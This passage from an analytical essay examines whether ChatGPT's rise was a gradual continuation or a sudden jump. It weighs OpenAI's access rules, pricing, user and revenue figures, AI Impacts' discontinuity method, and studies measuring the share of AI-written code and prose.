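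If training on dialogue added a great deal, developers did not have the model behind ChatGPT during those ten months. They had a related model that was worse at conversation, and OpenAI did not sell the chat-tuned model through the API until March 2023. The ten months would then show only that nobody made a hit from the worse model, and Habryka could accept that without changing his mind.

The evidence on whether access rules, price and interface held usage down is thin and mixed. ChatGPT's developers saw little gain on benchmarks but a big one from the conversational data. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that developers overwhelmingly preferred its instruction-tuned models to the base models, yet public use did not surge in the ten months before ChatGPT. This suggests that instruction tuning alone was not enough to cause the jump.

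The rules weaken Altman's argument even if the two models were nearly equal. If OpenAI would have rejected a general chatbot, the lack of one isn't evidence about whether the model was good enough to support it. One objection to Christiano's theory is that it implies hundreds of companies overlooked the API's best use. The rules soften this objection too, because OpenAI had largely forbidden that use.

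None of this explains why OpenAI waited to release a chatbot, since its rules did not bind the company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman recalled that OpenAI had discussed building a chatbot even before it launched the API, but "we just didn't think the model was good enough." By 2022 it thought it could improve the model with RLHF. GPT-4 finished training around August of that year, and OpenAI planned to launch its chatbot with GPT-4. Most of the staff had got used to GPT-4 and expected a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 to flop. Altman argued for releasing the GPT-3.5 version first, partly because he thought launching GPT-4 and a chat interface together would be too much of a shock.

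In Altman's account, weak models held back a chatbot in 2020, and a misjudgment of what the public would find impressive held it back in 2022. The 2022 part fits Christiano's view that the models were better than people realized. Altman was recalling events from more than two years earlier, but he had little to gain by saying his company was wrong about its most famous product.

### How much of the gap the barriers could explain

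The barriers affected some uses far more than others. OpenAI permitted copywriting tools, despite early limits on social media posts, and Jasper's growth slowed in 2022 even though OpenAI had already simplified its copywriting rules. Copilot, owned by OpenAI's partner Microsoft, was free for a year. User numbers for these products are a reasonable guide to demand for advertising copy and code completion at the time, but the number of people chatting with GPT-3 is a poor guide to demand for chat because OpenAI allowed so little of it.

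Copilot gives a rough idea of how much charging reduces usage, since only about a third as many developers subscribed in the first month as had joined the free preview. Casual chatbot users would probably be much less willing to pay than programmers. But even if 99% of ChatGPT's estimated users in January 2023 had refused to pay, the remaining million would have been two and a half times the number of Copilot's first-month subscribers. Price alone therefore cannot account for the gap between ChatGPT and the earlier products.

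Tuning alone cannot explain ChatGPT's popularity either. According to the commenter who credited ChatGPT's free release, Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational model long before and deliberately kept it for research. The public could not use it, and it generated almost no public excitement.

The Playground is the best test of whether the rules and the price held usage down, because people used the model there directly, without an application that needed approval. By September 2022 anyone in a supported country could sign up without a waiting list. OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022) listed $18 of free credit to use within three months, enough at the new price for about 18 of the long Davinci chats in the table. So for the last three months before ChatGPT, neither the rules nor the price stopped a curious person from talking to text-davinci-002, but the Playground never drew anything like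 ChatGPT's audience.

The remaining barriers were the interface and publicity. A visitor to the Playground who wanted a conversation had to know to write the opening of a script. Chat tuning removed that requirement, but a simple website that added the script automatically could also do so, as Rohrer's had in 2020. The access rules and price can explain why other companies did not build a popular free chatbot, and the lack of one probably accounts for a large part of the gap in user numbers. They cannot explain why so few people used OpenAI's own Playground to chat. A plain chat page and a better-trained model are both plausible explanations, but OpenAI introduced them on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate.

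## Whether the record shows a slope or a step

The causes of ChatGPT's popularity are hard to separate, but the dates when use, spending and AI-written text began to rise are easier to check. Christiano's view implies that these rose through 2021 and 2022, while Habryka's implies that they rose suddenly at the end of 2022.

### API traffic and ChatGPT's users

In March 2021 OpenAI reported that its API was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. API traffic would be the most direct measure of use in the GPT-3 years, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparable figure for 2022, and a single figure cannot show how fast traffic grew.

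The word count is also a poor measure of how much customers valued the words. It comes to about 6 billion tokens a day. At the list price of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, they would have cost $360,000 a day, or about $131 million a year, before any charge for prompts. OpenAI's total revenue in 2022 was reportedly $28 million. Most of the words must have come from smaller, cheaper models or gone to customers who paid little or nothing.

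ChatGPT's two early user counts measure different things. The million users in its first five days were sign-ups, which only OpenAI could have counted. The 100 million in January 2023 is an outside estimate of monthly users by the bank UBS. Later articles often repeat the UBS figure without a date or source.

If both numbers are about right, ChatGPT's audience grew a hundredfold in eight weeks, doubling every eight or nine days. Even if UBS's estimate was off by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time would be between seven and ten days.

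The free language-model game *AI Dungeon* had attracted many users suddenly before ChatGPT did, though ChatGPT drew ten times as many in its first week. The bigger difference was that the game's audience later stalled, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by June 2025, according to a company figure in GetLatka's *OpenAI Revenue* (2026). Curiosity may explain ChatGPT's first week, but not why its audience was still growing two and a half years later.

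### How many years of growth the jump was worth

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures sudden jumps in technology by calculating how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress, then subtracting the years that actually passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large."

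For something that grows by a fixed percentage each year, the calculation is:

years of progress = log(new level / old level) / log(1 + yearly growth rate)

Suppose the largest language-model product had 2 million users and doubled every year. A rise to 100 million would be fiftyfold, or about 5.6 doublings, which would take 5.6 years at that rate. If the count of 2 million was a year old, the jump would be 4.6 years ahead of the trend, less than half of what AI Impacts would call substantial.

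The answer depends almost entirely on the earlier growth rate. The table varies only that rate and keeps the start, finish and one-year gap the same.

| Earlier growth | Years needed to go from 2 million to 100 million | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every three months | 1.4 | 0.4 years |
| Doubling every year | 5.6 | 4.6 years |
| 40 percent a year | 11.6 | 10.6 years |
| 20 percent a year | 21.5 | 20.5 years |
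| 1 million more users each year | 98 | 97 years |
| None | Never gets there | No finite size |

A product that went from 1 million to 2 million users last year fits both the second and fifth rows, so the same two data points can give a jump of 4.6 years or 97 years. AI Impacts leans toward assuming percentage growth when the data are ambiguous. On that assumption, ChatGPT was a substantial jump only if earlier growth was slower than about 43 percent a year.

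The real numbers don't settle whether the rise was gradual or sudden. *AI Dungeon* had the largest reported audience. If that audience had kept doubling at the pace it did in the autumn of 2020, when it reached 2 million, it would have reached 100 million users in 1.4 years, about ten months before ChatGPT did. But it then stopped growing, so the trend is flat and can't be used to estimate the size of the jump to ChatGPT.

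It is much more natural to read AI Dungeon's record as flat, since few people looking at it in 2022 would have predicted ChatGPT's 100 million users by extending the game's one burst of growth. So the number of users did jump, though nobody can say how many years of gradual growth the jump equaled.

AI Impacts avoided measures that might jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the amount of seltzer delivered each week to one researcher's street after her household found a cheaper shop. The user count of the most popular AI product is more interesting, but it has a similar weakness, because a company can multiply it overnight by opening a free website, whether or not its models have improved.

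Steady progress has also produced sudden records in the past. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports AI Impacts' study of 37 trends, in which ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. One was the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger ships. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not count toward an Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace calculated that the Wright brothers' first plane would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it had had the range.

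Language models may have crossed a similar threshold when they could first handle an ordinary request without a carefully written prompt. That would fit both Christiano's belief in gradual improvement and Aschenbrenner's view that tuning removed an obstacle.

Another of Grace's cases involves a choice more than a threshold. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about 1 mile. Grace suspected that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. According to Altman, OpenAI likewise had the main components of ChatGPT for most of a year before it decided to release a chatbot.

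### OpenAI's revenue in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and was earning about $80 million a month by August 2023, according to a Fortune article that credits both figures to The Information (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*). The later figure is about 34 times the 2022 monthly average of $2.3 million. ChatGPT was free throughout 2022, so the $28 million is a fairly good measure of revenue from OpenAI's earlier products.

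OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was small. Jasper, one of its customers, had reached $72 million in annual recurring revenue by that November. That figure is a rate at the end of the year, so it is not quite comparable with OpenAI's income for the whole year, but Jasper's average over the year was about $57 million, still twice OpenAI's income.

Adding OpenAI's revenue to that of its customers would count a good deal of money twice, because some of the customers' revenue went to OpenAI. Sacra estimated that serving customers cost Jasper 40 percent of its revenue, which would have been $23 million for 2022. If half of that went to OpenAI, Jasper alone supplied about 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

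Other sources give much higher revenue figures for OpenAI in 2022. GetLatka's own company database, for example, listed $28 million for January 2021 and $200 million for January 2022. GetLatka has since said that both entries look a year too early. The $28 million belongs to 2022, and the $200 million was OpenAI's forecast for 2023, which Reuters reported in December 2022. The old entries implied that revenue grew sevenfold in the year before ChatGPT, which would have been strong evidence for Christiano's view.

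Figures for later years differ because some sources give income for the calendar year, while others multiply the latest month's income by twelve. For 2024 the two methods give $3.7 billion and about $6 billion. OpenAI has not published audited accounts, so all of these numbers come from journalists or the company.

The 34-fold rise cannot be credited to chat tuning alone. OpenAI started selling ChatGPT subscriptions for $20 a month in February 2023. In March it released GPT-4 and added its chat-tuned model to the API. Four million subscribers would account for the whole $80 million, but Taylor did not separate subscription revenue from API revenue. People may have been paying for better conversation or for a stronger model, and they could not pay for ChatGPT before February.

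OpenAI had expected its revenue to grow fast, but not this fast. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Reuters reported that the company forecast $200 million in revenue for 2023, a sevenfold rise, and $1 billion for 2024. By August 2023 it was earning at a rate of $960 million a year, close to its forecast for all of 2024.

OpenAI's later growth helps to estimate the size of the step. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. It had been $960 million three years earlier, so it doubled about every seven months. At that pace, revenue would have grown about fourfold between the middle of 2022 and August 2023. It actually grew 34-fold, about eight times as much, so revenue rose in one large step and then continued on a very steep slope.

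The step is smaller when the comparison includes companies that sold products built on these models. The combined annual recurring revenue of Jasper, Copy.ai and Copilot rose from perhaps $45 million at the end of 2021 to at most $130 million in November 2022. At the same percentage rate, it would have taken about 21 more months to reach OpenAI's $960 million. OpenAI reached that figure in nine months, about a year ahead of the earlier trend.

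Leaving Copilot out lowers the earlier growth rate and raises the estimate to about three years. Both estimates are far below ten years, though they are rough because they depend on two dates and a mix of products, and the August 2023 figure covers only OpenAI. Revenue from GPT-3-era products was growing fast enough that 2023 looks like an acceleration of existing growth.

### Code written by AI

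Researchers have a continuous series for code that starts before Copilot. Daniotti et al. (2026) examined more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) that 160,097 programmers made to open-source Python projects on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

To train a detector, the researchers needed examples of the same kind of function written by people and by AI. They collected functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed, and added some from later test sets because programming styles change. One language model then described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Using two models kept the AI version from copying the original too closely. Given one function of each kind, the detector rated the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96 percent of the time.

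An earlier draft, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), drew on 80 million commits and put the AI-written share of new American code at 0 percent in 2020 and 30.1 percent in December 2024. A summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the study, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, gives about 5 percent for 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so nearly all of the 5 percent came before it.

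The share climbed unevenly, with abrupt shifts that Daniotti et al. describe as coinciding with the Copilot preview in 2021, the launch of ChatGPT, and the arrival of GPT-4 and similar models in 2023. The pattern also differed by country. India lagged at first, then caught up rapidly from 2023 and reached 20 percent by the end of 2024.

This series rose from 0 to 5 percent between 2020 and 2022, or 2.5 percentage points a year. At that rate the next 24 points would have taken almost ten years, but they took a little under two and a half, about seven years less. That difference includes the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else released before the end of 2024.

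The 5 percent figure is the one that matters most for the years before ChatGPT, and it is also the shakiest. Any detector flags some human code by mistake. Daniotti and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

AI share = (d − f) / (t − f)

where d is the share of all functions that the detector flags, f is the share of human-written functions it flags by mistake, and t is the share of AI-written functions it correctly flags.

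Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that t is 95 percent and f is 8 percent. If the detector flags 12 percent of functions, the formula gives an AI share of 4.6 percent. But if f is actually 10 percent, the share falls to 2.4 percent, and if f is 6 percent, it rises to 6.7 percent. Suppose instead that the detector flags 33 percent, as it might for late 2024. With the same errors in f, the result ranges only from about 27 to 30 percent. A small error in the false-positive rate could therefore halve the 2022 estimate while barely changing the 2024 one.

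The zero for 2020 is somewhat reassuring. The researchers measured the false-positive rate mostly on functions from 2018, so if human style had since drifted toward what the detector flags, the corrected share for 2020 would already have been above zero.

Daniotti and colleagues also ran a placebo test. Any AI use detected in the years before AI coding tools must be an error, so it should be unrelated to how much code a person produces. They found no statistically significant relationship, although one result was right at the usual cutoff. The test did not check the adoption estimates directly. It also treated everything before 2022 as free of AI, but the Copilot preview had begun in June 2021.

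Two features of the method probably make Copilot's early effect look too small. The AI examples came from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, all released after ChatGPT, and none came from Codex. Because Codex continued a programmer's own file, its output may look more human than the later chat models' output. The detector also considered only functions with more than 80 percent of their lines changed, so it would not count a programmer who accepted a few lines from Copilot inside a function written mostly by hand.

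Correcting for these would raise the share before ChatGPT and shrink the later steps. The correction might be large, since people mainly used Copilot to finish single lines.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files that credited an AI tool by name. Of 82,413 results, about 92 percent named ChatGPT and 7 percent named Copilot. Copilot's small share may understate its importance, because people rarely credit a tool that finishes their lines as they type and are more likely to mention a chatbot from which they have copied a whole block of code. The search was also a single snapshot taken fifteen months after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence about which tools people were using in 2022.

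The share of code that AI writes measures use, which can rise much faster than output. Daniotti et al. found that a rise in AI use from 0 to 29 percent was associated with only 3.6 percent more commits, and they found the gain only among experienced programmers.

### Prose written by AI

The record for ordinary writing looks quite different. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-written text in 687,241 consumer complaints to an American financial regulator, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304.3 million job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. Their data begin in January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's release. Their method estimates the share for a whole collection rather than judging individual documents.

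In those eleven months, the estimates were about 1.5 percent for complaints, 2 to 3 percent for press releases and up to 2 percent for job postings, no higher than the method's normal error. The share in complaints began to rise three or four months after ChatGPT's release and reached 15.3 percent by August 2023. On Newswire, a press-release service, the share reached 24.3 percent by December 2023 and hardly changed after that.

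ChatGPT already had a huge audience in January 2023, but people's letters and companies' announcements changed only around March. Many people evidently tried the chatbot for some time before using it for writing they sent to others. GPT-4 also arrived in March, which makes it harder to tell which model people were responding to, although at first only paying users had access to GPT-4.

Jasper already had more than 70,000 subscribers paying for help with marketing copy in 2022, and some of them must have written press releases with it. The line could still have stayed flat that year because the collection holds around 16,000 releases a month. Jasper's customers could have written 1 percent of them, about 160, without pushing the estimate outside its usual range. Most of the subscribers were writing advertisements and blog posts, which Liang and colleagues did not study.

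The method may also be bad at recognizing GPT-3's prose. Methods of this kind need samples of AI text, and their estimates depend heavily on which model and prompts produced the samples. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* that two groups used this approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35 and 18 percent. If the samples came from chat models, the writing of a base model, which imitates ordinary web pages, would be easier to miss. The prose series could therefore understate use before ChatGPT for the same reason as the code series.

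Holzwarth and colleagues avoided the need for AI samples by tracking 379 words that became suddenly more common in scientific writing, among them "delves" and "potential." They applied this to almost 1.2 million biomedical papers. For each set of words, they extended the trend of 2018 to 2022 to estimate how many papers would have used them without AI, and compared that with the actual number. If q is the share of papers that use a word and p is the share expected without AI, then

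AI share ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

The word "these," for example, appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 percent. The formula gives 0.17 / 0.67, so AI contributed to at least 25 percent of abstracts. Larger sets of words give higher and tighter estimates. For full papers, the estimates were 19 percent in 2023, 52 percent in 2024 and 77 percent in 2025, with 89 percent in the last month.

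This method treats 2018 to 2022 as the period without AI, so it cannot detect any use in those years. If a scientist polished a paper with GPT-3 in 2022, that paper would be counted in the baseline. The results therefore show how use grew after ChatGPT, but not whether scientists used AI before it.

That growth was gradual. The share of abstracts rose by 22 points each year, from 9 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025. But Liang and colleagues found that AI writing had leveled off by 2024. They suggested that either most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or newer models had become harder to detect. The biomedical results fit the second explanation better, though scientists may simply have adopted AI writing more slowly than companies did. In either case, AI-assisted prose started from almost nothing in early 2023, with no measurable rise before then.

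### Which series show a slope, a step or several steps

| Series | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| API traffic | 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021 | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| Users of the largest product | 1 to 2 million a month | About 100 million in January 2023 | One step |
| OpenAI's revenue | $28 million in 2022 | $960 million a year by August 2023 | One step, then a slope |
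| Revenue of Jasper, Copy.ai and Copilot | $45 million to at most $130 million in 11 months | Flat or falling at Jasper and Copy.ai | Slope |
| AI-written Python in the US | 0 percent in 2020, about 5 percent in 2022 | 29 percent by the end of 2024 | Several steps |
| AI-written complaints and press releases | Within the margin of error | About 15 to 24 percent by the end of 2023 | One delayed step |
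| AI-assisted biomedical papers | Assumed to be zero | 19, 52 and 77 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | A bend, then a slope |

Grace found that many apparent jumps were the start of faster growth, and the last row fits that pattern. OpenAI's revenue partly fits it too, since it has kept doubling every seven months or so from its new level.

The clear slope before ChatGPT is in spending on products built on the models, nearly all of it by marketers and programmers. The difference between the series for code and prose fits this pattern. Programmers had Copilot, which was free for a year and worked inside software they already used, and the share of code written by AI took its first step up in 2021. People writing complaints or press releases had no free tool made for them, and their writing showed no visible sign of AI until 2023.
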